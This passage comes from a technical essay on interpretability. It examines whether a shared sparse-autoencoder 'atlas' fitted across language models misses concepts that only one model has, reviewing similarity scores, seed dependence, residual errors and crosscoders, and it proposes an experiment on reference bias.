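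For at least some of the five rejected models, a technical cause, such as a few entries with enormous values, seems more likely than a difference in concepts. If the models used different concepts, at least a few scores would probably fall in the middle, but there were none between 5% and 98%. The screen also used a form of linear regression, which did much worse than a rotation in Puri and colleagues' tests, and their Gemma atlas transferred to Llama and to a Mistral model. Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma 3 in their joint dictionary, which explained about 95% as much of that model's variation as the model's own dictionary did. Whatever the cause of the rejections, the shared space contains nothing from those five models.

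### Is an average plural?

Using more contributors does not by itself make a reference plural. The human reference genome GRCh38 draws on more than 20 donors and still produces reference bias. Averaging several models similarly reduces them to a single point. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes the result of generalized Procrustes analysis as a barycenter, or centre of mass.

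The average of several models' representations lies closest to the majority. Suppose three models represent a text in the same way and a fourth represents it differently, at a distance of 1. The average is a quarter of the way from the three to the fourth. Each of the three has a squared error of 1/16, and the fourth has 9/16, nine times as much. If the three are similar because they learned from the same web pages, the average counts one source of evidence three times.

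The choice of members can strengthen this effect. Achara and colleagues added candidate models one at a time to a space built from five image models and measured whether classifiers then transferred better among the original five. They recommend judging candidates on several criteria, including agreement with the existing average. In their results, agreement alone was a poor guide, and a strict filter on it would have excluded some of the most useful models. A ResNet-50 with an agreement of 0.740 improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while a ConvNeXt model aligned on outline drawings, with an agreement of 0.742, reduced it by 0.2 points. The candidate with the highest agreement, 0.860, added only 0.5 points.

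Adding models to the reference may not help much if they resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues built the bus from two, three and four source models, 71%, 72% and 73% of the variation in OLMo's activations remained after the round trip. They tried only one combination of each size, and this measure would not detect a rare concept contributed by the extra models.

A joint dictionary represents several models better because it can list a concept that only one model has, rather than averaging it away. Thasarathan's DINOv2 features show that this is possible. Such a dictionary is closer to a pangenome, which keeps different versions of a sequence side by side. It still tends to favour shared features, as do crosscoders, the joint dictionaries that researchers use to look for differences between models. But a concept would no longer be missing just because one particular model lacked it.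 If Gemma had no feature for fortresses and Qwen did, a dictionary trained on both could include one, provided the training texts mentioned fortresses often enough.

For a new model, a joint dictionary helps with concepts that at least one of its source models already had. If a concept is new to all of them, such as an event that happened after their training, a frozen dictionary built from four models lacks an entry for it, just as an atlas built from one model does.

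## How much of a new model a shared map covers

Supporters of a single atlas expect an alignment map to cover most of what a new model represents, while critics expect it to cover only what all models have in common. Researchers have measured the similarity of language models in many ways, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the measures average over.

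### What a similarity score measures

To compare two models, researchers run the same texts through both and collect the activations in two tables, A and B, with one row per text. A common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, define as

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

Here each column has an average of zero, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a rotated or evenly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

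A score near 1 can hide a lot. Suppose each model puts 90% of its variation into a direction that both share and 10% into a direction of its own. AᵀA and BᵀB are then both diag(90, 10), and AᵀB is diag(90, 0), so

CKA = 90² / (90² + 10²) = 8,100 / 8,200 ≈ 0.99

The score is almost perfect even though a tenth of each model's variation has no counterpart in the other, because squaring reduces the influence of small shares. A narrow concept like the chess fortress would account for far less than a tenth of the variation, so a model could lack it with no visible change in the score.

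Technical effects can also raise or lower scores. Gröger and colleagues show that models with long activation vectors score well even when they are unrelated, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further. Noise lowers scores. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) compares language models with a vision model and reports a CKA of 0.004 for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 0.919 for the same layer after a correction for noise. A correction that large depends heavily on its assumptions, but it shows that a low score is poor evidence that two models have little in common.

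Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured agreement between models at different levels of detail. For each of 16 models, they ranked all pairs of texts by the distance between their activations, and correlated the rankings of different models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts. It fell to 0.31 when they counted only the nearest 20% of the collection to each text, and to about 0.10 when they counted only the nearest 0.5%.

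They also built an artificial example with 20 points in five groups. Both models put the groups in the same places but arranged the members within each group differently. The overall correlation was 0.93, but the correlation among nearest neighbours was −0.16. Two real models could similarly place chess texts together, far from recipes, but differ in which chess texts they place close to each other. The atlas label "chess" would then transfer well from one model to the other, while a narrower label such as "fortress" would transfer badly.

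Part of the drop in the real models may be statistical, because correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range of distances. Wu and Khosla also found that fine distinctions often survive. The correlation was 0.50 within groups of sentences that had the same meaning but different wording, compared with 0.48 for a varied set of sentences. It was 0.33 within groups that shared only their grammatical form.

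Larger collections of texts make the test harder, since each item has closer neighbours to tell apart. Huh and colleagues measured how well language and image models agree on 1,024 captioned pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the measurement with a million and finds that the tendency of better language models to agree more with image models is much weaker. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds that alignment approaches zero as the criterion for agreement on distances gets stricter. Both results are evidence against using an atlas for narrow concepts, but not against using it for broad ones.

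### Models that learned different languages

Some of the best evidence for a single atlas comes from models that learned from entirely different texts. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took small models that had each learned one of nine languages and gave each pair the same sentences in translation. The average CKA at the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. Agreement was higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic) and rose steadily with the amount of training text.

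They then fitted a rotation between each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences. For new sentences, the rotation ranked the correct translation first 88.7% of the time. More flexible maps predicted the activations more accurately but ranked the correct translation first less often, about 81% of the time. The part of the activations that the rotation failed to reproduce was spread over many directions, mostly outside the receiving model's main ones. This part could include rare concepts, though noise would look much the same.

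A last experiment tested whether the receiving model could use the transferred activations. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and took its activations at the word "France". They rotated these and put them into the German model in place of its activations for another country. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave the first country's capital a higher probability than before. The figure was 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself, and about 50% for random activations. This is a modest standard, because the capital did not have to become the model's top answer. Still, the researchers had fitted the rotation on whole sentences, not on this task. For well-known facts, a simple map evidently carries over content that the receiving model can use.

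### Top layers and middle layers

Two studies suggest that a shared map works only near a model's output. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* tests whether a rotation into a common space can match a short text in one model to the same text among 32 candidates in another. One of the five models, Mamba, has a fundamentally different design from the others. At the final layer, the match was right 91% of the time on one set of texts and 93% on another, where guessing would give 3%. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, it was right only 26% to 40% of the time.

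Gorbett and Jana got a starker result with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They mapped Qwen's activations into Llama's space and used Llama's output head, the final step that turns an activation into a choice of token, to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. With activations from the top layer, this combination got 70% right, the same as Qwen alone, and the reverse combination got 58%, the same as Llama alone. With activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up, both combinations got 0%. They conclude that the models' outputs are compatible, but that this is not evidence of shared reasoning.

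That would be a serious problem for an atlas if it held generally, because researchers often look for concepts in the middle layers. But both results have other possible explanations. An output head is trained on the final layer, so it may produce nonsense from a middle layer even if the map is perfect. In the study of five architectures, the rotation used only the 100 strongest directions, and in the middle layers of four of the models, two directions account for at least 98% of the variation. Linear maps without these restrictions were right 56% to 67% of the time in the same layers.

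Zhou and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Their rotations worked best in the middle layers, where the English-to-French rotation found the right translation 98% of the time. But their models had the same architecture, and they fitted each rotation on thousands of sentences, while the study of five architectures used only 128 texts at a time. Middle layers are harder for some methods, but there is little reason to think that the middle layers of different models have nothing in common.

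A map can also fail because two models split text into different tokens. Gorbett and Jana generated text with 23 pairs of models by feeding one model's activations into the other's output head. The quality of the text correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that lined up. Fewer than 23% of Gemma's tokens lined up with those of models from other families, and pairing it with them produced poor text. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues' screen rejected five of nine models, including Gemma 3. Puri and colleagues avoid the problem in their own Gemma atlas by comparing whole passages, but this ignores where in a passage a concept appears.

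### Unfamiliar kinds of text

A map also depends on the texts used to fit it. The researchers fitted the common space for the five architectures to ordinary sentences, then tested it on other kinds of text. Each kind had ten examples, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Kind of text | Correct match found first |
|---|---|
| Commands | 90% |
| Plain lists | 90% |
| Prose with many numbers | 81% |
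| Mathematical expressions | 30% |
| Notation with many symbols and few numbers | 24% |

With only ten examples per row, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between prose and notation is large. The gap may come from the texts used for fitting rather than from the models. Accuracy on computer code and languages other than English was also low at first, at 45%. It rose to 84% when the researchers added examples of both to the fitting texts, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by only two points.

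Gorbett and Jana tested this with embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They fitted maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then used them to sort other texts into categories. When sorting news by topic, the mapped versions were right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% without a map. When sorting questions by type, they were right 58% to 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 97% without a map. Adding 128 example questions to the fitting texts raised the mapped versions' accuracy on questions to between 81% and 87%.

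These results support using a single atlas when people know which concepts they are looking for, since adding a modest number of relevant texts recovers much of what the atlas misses. They offer less support for using it to find unknown concepts, because nobody would know which texts to add.

Wu and Khosla tested text further from ordinary language. Agreement between models was highest for natural sentences and fell to 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences with invented words in place of the meaningful ones, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Much agreement remained even when the words had no meaning, so some of any similarity score probably reflects things like spelling and word length rather than shared concepts.

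In another test, they gave one model a sentence and the other an altered version. Swapping the people in "The president advised the doctor" barely changed the agreement score, so the score is a poor test of whether both models represent who advised whom. Adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle", cut the score from 0.43 to 0.18. The models therefore share more than a list of the words in a sentence, but a high score does not show which relations between the words they share.

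### Rare words

The finding that bears most directly on reference bias concerns frequency. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, sorted common English words from most to least frequent and compared models on 500 words at a time. For each word, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each of two models and counted how many were the same. Agreement fell steadily as the words became rarer, in pairs of language models as well as in pairs that included an embedding model. The decline closely followed

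agreement ≈ a − b/√f

where f is how often a word occurs, and a and b are constants for each pair of models. Rare words often consist of several tokens, and they include more nouns than the commonest words do, so either could have caused the decline. The trend remained when the researchers used only single-token words, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

Their explanation resembles the margin of error in a poll. A model learns a word from the occasions on which it appears in training, and the error in such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. They write a model's representation of an item X as

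representation = A(Z ∘ M) + η

Z records which attributes X has and is the same for every model. M is how strongly a particular model weights each attribute, A contains that model's directions, ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and η is the error left over from training. Two models mostly agree on a common word because they share Z and η is small. For a rare word, each model has a large error of its own, and a map cannot turn one model's error into the other's.

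Suppose one word makes up one in 10,000 words of text and another makes up one in a million. The value of 1/√f is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the formula subtracts ten times as much from the agreement for the rarer word. The formula must fail for sufficiently rare words, since agreement can't fall below zero. The study also covers only fairly common words and models with at most 4 billion parameters. Rare words appear more times in the training data of larger models, so the same loss of agreement would probably occur at lower frequencies.

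This evidence is about words, and a feature in an atlas is usually broader or narrower than a word. If concepts follow the same pattern, rare ones have three disadvantages: a dictionary is more likely to omit them, they have little influence on the alignment map, and the two models agree less about them to begin with. The models may agree less because they have different concepts or because both learned the same one badly. Either way, someone reading the new model would get an unreliable label.

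In the same study, Bangachev and colleagues also compared models using the strengths of SAE features instead of activations. Agreement about nearest neighbours usually rose, especially between image and text models. This result favours atlases, because it suggests that features are a good basis for comparing models. However, the researchers first removed features that fired on fewer than one item in 100,000, as probable noise. This was reasonable, but it also excluded the rarest concepts from the test.

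### A close fit that the receiving model could not use

Even a map that fits well may lose something important. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) chose Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which should be easy to connect because they come from the same family and split text into the same tokens. A linear map from the smaller model to the larger explained 88% of the variation in the larger model's activations, once these were scaled to equal length. The average cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means that two directions are identical.

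Both models read a passage and a question that required combining several facts. Partway through, Zhang and Xin inserted the smaller model's translated activations into the larger one, and they checked whether its reply contained the right answer. These are the results for 396 questions:

| What the larger model received | Replies with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, put back in | 8.8% |
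| A small amount of the translated activations, added to its own | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Random activations of the normal length | 0.0% |

The slight gain from adding translated activations is well within chance, but this is only weak evidence against transfer. The larger model had already processed the whole question, so the smaller model's activations may have had nothing useful to add. The damage from replacing activations is more informative. The translated activations were about eighty times too short, but correcting their length barely helped, so their directions must also have been wrong in ways that affected the model.

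Zhou and colleagues had more success, but they replaced activations only at a country's name and needed only one probability to move in the right direction. Zhang and Xin replaced the model's state for an entire text and needed a correct answer at the end. Using an atlas is closer to what Zhou and colleagues did, since a reader only has to recognise a concept and the subject model keeps using its own activations. Zhang and Xin's negative result covers one pair of small models and one task, so it isn't a general argument against atlases, but it does show that a map can score 0.97 on a measure of fit and still miss things that a model depends on.

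### Features that depend on the random seed

Some gaps in an atlas come from the random numbers that SAE training starts with, rather than from differences between models. A setting called the seed determines these numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

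Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The features that fired most often tended to appear in all nine, and those that fired least often in only one. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. So whether an atlas includes a rare concept can depend on chance.

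*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half of features persist across seeds, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more persistence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

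The features that almost never reappeared fired less often than the stable ones and were more likely to respond to word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. As a group, they also covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, even though the individual features differed. The information behind a missing feature may therefore still be in the atlas, divided among features with other labels. But an average effect on predictions doesn't reliably show how much a rarely firing feature matters.

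How well a dictionary rebuilds activations shows little about such differences. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used different amounts of data to train SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the model behind Puri and colleagues' atlas. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the 500-million-token SAE. For an SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did.

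This weakens the case against using one model, because more dictionaries for the same model would fill some of the gaps. Suppose a rare feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one dictionary. If the dictionaries are independent, the chance that at least one of five contains it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But the dictionaries would have to start from different seeds. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its collection, which supplied Puri's atlas, started from the same seed.

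How researchers combine the dictionaries also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the original size from the features that reappeared most often. This dictionary rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and depended much less on the seed. But choosing features because they reappear favours common concepts over rare ones, so keeping the whole pool would be better for an atlas meant to catch what is new.

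## Whether a missing concept leaves a visible trace

Even a large pool of dictionaries will lack some of a new model's concepts. The harm depends on what the reader of the atlas sees. An unusually weak match or a large residual warns the reader, who can then train a dictionary on the new model itself. If the atlas instead gives a familiar label with the usual score, the reader gets no warning. The descriptions of OLMo's activations that left out sentiment gave none either. The nearest evidence on how often a missing concept does or doesn't produce a warning comes from experiments on single models' dictionaries.

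### A pig read as a cow

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to answer questions about 18 animals, such as how long a cow typically lives. They then trained a stack of three SAEs on its activations, with some features reserved for known concepts. The first SAE has a reserved feature for each animal, the second has one for each of six classes (mammals, birds, amphibians, fish, insects and molluscs), and the third has one for vertebrates and one for invertebrates.

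Next they asked 100 questions about each of 24 other animals. GPT-2's original training data presumably included text about pigs, so the concept was missing only from the dictionary. The 18 animal features were trained with a forced choice that had no "none of these" option, and the strongest feature usually belonged to a close relative of the animal in the question. For pigs it was the cow feature, for newts salamander, and for tuna salmon.

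The scores did contain a usable sign that a concept was missing. The top score for unknown animals was typically half that for known animals, and 72.5% of the questions about unknown animals scored below the 5th percentile of known cases. In a parallel experiment with biographical facts, such as the name of a person's uncle or high school, 98.0% of the questions about unknown kinds of fact fell below that level. But the researchers' rule for withholding an answer, which uses a 10% margin, withheld only 12.9% of the answers about unknown animals, so most of the wrong labels were still given.

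This method is less usable when new concepts are rare, because a cutoff at the 5th percentile also flags 5% of known cases by definition. If 100 of 1,000 questions are about unknown animals, the cutoff flags about 73 of them and 45 of the other 900, so roughly 60% of the warnings are correct. If only 10 are about unknown animals, it flags about 7 of them and 50 of the rest, so only one warning in eight is correct. An auditor looking for something rare in a new model is probably closer to the second situation.

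The broader features did better. They gave the right class for 63.9% of the questions, where guessing would give 16.7%, and correctly separated vertebrates from invertebrates for 76.1%. They put half of the unknown animals in the right class at least 99% of the time, and most errors came from a few animals, including sparrows, goldfish and slugs. Still, an atlas with broad and narrow labels could use the label "mammal" when its match for "cow" is weak.

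The score might drop less with an ordinary atlas than with this one, because a new concept would often have a closer relative among 16,000 features than a pig has among 18 animals. To notice the drop, the reader also has to see the raw score, which Puri and colleagues' confidence measure hides.

### A class left out of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ran a similar test on SAEs without reserved features. They used the image model DINOv3's activations on pictures from ten classes, including chain saws and tench (a freshwater fish). They trained some SAEs on all ten classes and others on all but tench. Then they looked for the feature, or the combination of features firing together, that best picked out each class.

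Their measure, F1, combines precision P, the share of selected pictures that belong to the class, with recall R, the share of the class that the features select:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one type of SAE, a single feature identified tench with a score of 0.98 when the training pictures included tench. When they were left out, the best combination of features scored 0.80. In another type, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Its features, learned from other classes, still found 61% of the tench pictures, and 94% of the pictures they selected showed tench. Scores for the other nine classes hardly changed.

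Zhang and colleagues suggest a drop in one class alone might be a sign of a novel concept. But they needed labeled pictures of tench to choose the features and calculate the drop. Someone who did not know about tench would see only familiar features firing together and have no score to compare. Tench were also the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so a less distinctive class might do worse.

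In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues created artificial activations that lay outside all the known classes. Only 2.2% of these fell into the regions selected for the classes, so an input that resembles nothing in the training data is unlikely to get a familiar label by accident. However, they generated the points in random directions, and they note that such points may be easier to exclude than ones close to a known concept. The result may therefore not hold for a missing concept like a pig, which is close to a cow, or a chess fortress, which is close to other drawn endings.

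### A label that stops working

A concept can also go unnoticed in some texts even when it has an accurately labeled feature. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert exactly between them, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in their letters.

Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. The study selected features that fired on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose labels described content rather than language or style. If such a label is right, the feature should fire on every version of the sentence. These are the shares of cases in which it did not:

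| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, except when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic. The label doesn't indicate this exception, and a manual check of a sample of such features found that most labels fit the passages where the features fired most strongly.

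The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the features were selected, since each had already fired on an English and a Russian version. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets does not have this problem. In layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. Karne suspects that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. That explanation fits the pattern but has not been tested.

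Most of the meaning carries over between alphabets. Karne's earlier *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that the same sentence activates largely the same features in both, and that changing the alphabet makes less difference than rewording the sentence. A more general feature, perhaps one for sport, may also fire when "Olympic athletes" does not. But people who search an atlas usually look up one label, and if its feature does not fire, they don't have even a weak score to question. The texts on which the label works may change again if someone applies it to a second model.

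### What the residual contains

The most direct sign of a gap should be what the dictionary fails to rebuild. For an activation x, an SAE produces an approximation x̂, and the reconstruction error is the difference:

e = x − x̂

If the dictionary has no direction for fortresses, and no combination of its directions can replace one, the fortress part of x should end up in e. But e also contains a lot of other things.

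Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of several hundred SAEs, including many from Gemma Scope, the source of Puri and colleagues' atlas. They found the errors easier to predict than expected. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error itself, and another predicted over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

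Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that a linear function can predict and the rest. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries have not learned. In the middle layers, the rest stays about the same size as dictionaries grow, if the number of active features is held fixed. New SAEs trained on this remainder rebuilt it poorly, and their features were harder to interpret. A large error is therefore weak evidence of missing concepts, since much of it would probably remain with any dictionary of this kind. A rise in the error on one kind of text is more informative.

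Specialised text does produce such a rise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On that text, Gemma Scope's errors were larger and contained more linear structure, which a dictionary could in principle have learned. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) repaired gaps of this sort by freezing a general SAE for a Qwen model and training a second, small SAE of 1,024 features on the first one's errors in one kind of text. Adding the two outputs raised the share of variation explained from 57% to 72% for chemistry and from 46% to 73% for Russian. For ordinary English web text, it stayed at about 72%.

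This is good evidence that people can extend an atlas without redoing the old labels, once they know what it lacks. But Koriagin and colleagues chose chemistry and Russian in advance. A single missing concept is also a much smaller gap than a whole language, and it may appear too rarely to change the average error.

An alarm for individual texts would help with rare concepts. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple children's stories without typing errors, and then showed it stories with errors added. When every word had one, the model's activations set off nearly 30% more features than the clean version did. So unfamiliar input led to additional labels, most of them probably spurious, as well as a larger reconstruction error. Their alarm combines the two signs:

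score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training texts, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature fires in those texts. Rare features count for more because the logarithm is about 2.2 for a feature that fires on one token in ten and 6.9 for one that fires on one in a thousand.

Typing errors in half of the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7, about 8%. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. Suresh and colleagues mainly use the score to choose texts for further training, for which an average difference is enough. The score would be a weak indicator for a single passage, and one new concept is a much smaller disturbance than errors in half of the words.

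Other studies differ on which sign to watch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) detects unfamiliar pictures from feature strengths alone. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) replaces features with regions of the activation space and warns that an unfamiliar activation may be assigned to the nearest region even when none fits. The error is high in that case, so software that reports the error alongside the match can alert users to a forced match.

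A small error does not prove that a dictionary is complete, either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Korznikov and others with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variation, but only three of the directions had a close match in the dictionary. A third type recovered nearly all 3,200 under the same conditions, so the result depends heavily on the SAE's design.

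The survey also describes work by Gurnee and others on a component that typically made up only 6% to 7% of a concept's representation. Swapping this component for another concept's brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else. A residual of a few percent could therefore contain something that matters to the model's behaviour, though nobody has shown that SAEs tend to miss such components.

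### A test for reference bias

These experiments suggest a direct test of an atlas. The design below is a new, unpublished proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

Researchers would make up 100 concepts, such as brands (like Wu and Che's dessert), card-game tactics and legal rules. They would train the subject model on passages about all 100 and keep a copy without this training. They would then use a simple classifier on the subject model's own activations to test whether it had learned each concept, and replace any it hadn't.

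They would then make two atlases from two copies of another model. One copy would learn the first 50 concepts and the other the remaining 50. The researchers would train and label a dictionary for each copy, with identical settings, and check that it had entries for that copy's 50 concepts. Reading all 100 concepts through both atlases would give 100 readings with the concept in the atlas and 100 without it. Each atlas would supply half of each group, so a general difference in quality between the atlases could not explain the result. The alignment method and the texts used to fit it must also be the same for both, because biastools showed in genetics how much the alignment method alone can change the results.

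*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) is a partial precedent. It reads an edited copy of an image-generating model with a dictionary trained only on the original, so the edit cannot influence the dictionary.

For each reading, the researchers would translate the subject model's activations on passages about the concept and record the strongest labels. If the best match fell below the 5th percentile for familiar concepts, the answer would be "not found". Otherwise, people who did not know which atlas had supplied the labels would judge whether these singled out the new concept (correct) or pointed to something else (wrong). Suppose the results were:

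| | Correct | Wrong | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas has the concept | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Atlas lacks the concept | 5 | 65 | 30 |

There were 75 fewer correct answers when entries were missing. Wrong answers rose by 57, from 8 to 65, and "not found" answers rose by 18, from 12 to 30, so about three quarters of the additional failures would mislead the reader. The first row shows how many errors occur even when the reference is complete. Without it, all 65 wrong answers would seem to come from the missing entries.

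The untouched copy can process passages about the concepts without having learned them, so it shows how much of these results comes from the texts themselves. If atlases that include the concept return its label in only 6 of 100 readings of the untouched copy, then most of the 80 correct answers for the trained model reflect what that model learned. But if atlases that lack the concept return "not found" in 24 of 100 readings of the untouched copy, compared with 30 for the trained model, the difference is only about one standard error. The warning would then be mainly a response to unfamiliar wording, and the test could not show that it detects new concepts.

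The researchers should also report the residual. Let x be the subject model's activation, y the atlas model's activation at the same point in the same text, ŷ the atlas dictionary's approximation of y, and T the alignment map from the atlas model to the subject model. Then

x − Tŷ = (x − Ty) + T(y − ŷ)

The first part is what the atlas model's activation fails to predict, so a concept that the atlas model never learned should appear there. The second part is what the atlas dictionary leaves out, so a concept that only the dictionary lacks should appear there. Translating x into the atlas and back would be a poor substitute, because a square rotation can always be reversed exactly. The round-trip error would be zero even if the rotation had paired unrelated directions.

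Suppose the residual is 40% of the variation on familiar passages and 43% on passages about concepts the atlas lacks. If the untouched copy's residual on those same passages is 42%, only one percentage point would come from what the subject model had learned, even though the atlas mislabeled 65 of the 100 concepts. Anyone who looked only at the residual would think the atlas was adequate.

Other results would lead to different conclusions. In these examples, the atlas still gets 80 right when it has the concept:

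| Atlas lacks the concept (correct / wrong / not found) | "Not found" in the untouched copy | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 12 / 18 | 15 | Combinations of existing labels usually describe new concepts well enough, so reference bias is small. |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 10 | The gaps are real but visible. One atlas is a reasonable first step, followed by a new dictionary for whatever it flags. |
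| 5 / 15 / 80 | 75 | The warning responds to unfamiliar text, whether or not the model has learned the concept. |

If the atlases got only 20 right even for concepts they had, the researchers would learn little about reference bias from the test. They would first have to improve the alignment map or the labels.

The texts used to fit the map should at first include passages about all 100 concepts. Otherwise, the map may not be able to connect the subject model's new directions with the matching atlas entries. A second run without those passages would be closer to a real audit and would show how much the atlas depends on them.

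The main weakness of the design is that people invented the concepts and can name them. A model may also represent something it learned from a few hundred added passages differently from something it learned over its whole training. The results would therefore be more reliable for new products and events than for concepts people have no name for.

A simpler version needs no new training of either model. Researchers could delete the chess entries from an existing atlas, fit the map again, and see whether Llama's chess neurons are now labeled "board games", given an unrelated label, or matched unusually weakly. The atlas model would still represent chess, so this would imitate a gap in the dictionary, not a concept the atlas model had never learned. But it could cover thousands of familiar concepts and show whether a missing entry is easier to detect for common concepts than for rare ones.

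## Which model-specific concepts have been found, and whether they matter

Several teams have searched real models for concepts that one model has and another lacks, rather than inventing concepts as in the proposed test. Most used a crosscoder, a joint dictionary with separate output directions for each model. The teams found a few differences that change what a model tells its users, and many more that probably come from the method.

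### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. It takes in two models' activations on the same text, x and y, and computes a single list of feature strengths f from both. (Thasarathan's joint dictionary encodes one model at a time.) Each feature i has a direction aᵢ in model A and a direction bᵢ in model B, and the crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same strengths. Leaving out constant offsets:

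x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + f₃a₃ + …

y ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

A feature is therefore the same in both models if it fires on the same texts, whichever way its two directions point. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

where x̂ and ŷ are the rebuilt activations and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding the two lengths separately helps features that belong to one model to stand out. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A and a useless length of 0.1 in model B. The sum makes the useless part cost 10% extra, so training tends to remove it. If the penalty used the combined length √(‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²), the extra cost would be only 0.5%.

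After training, researchers sort the features by relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A, a value near 0 means it helps rebuild only model B, and a value of 0.5 means it matters equally to both.

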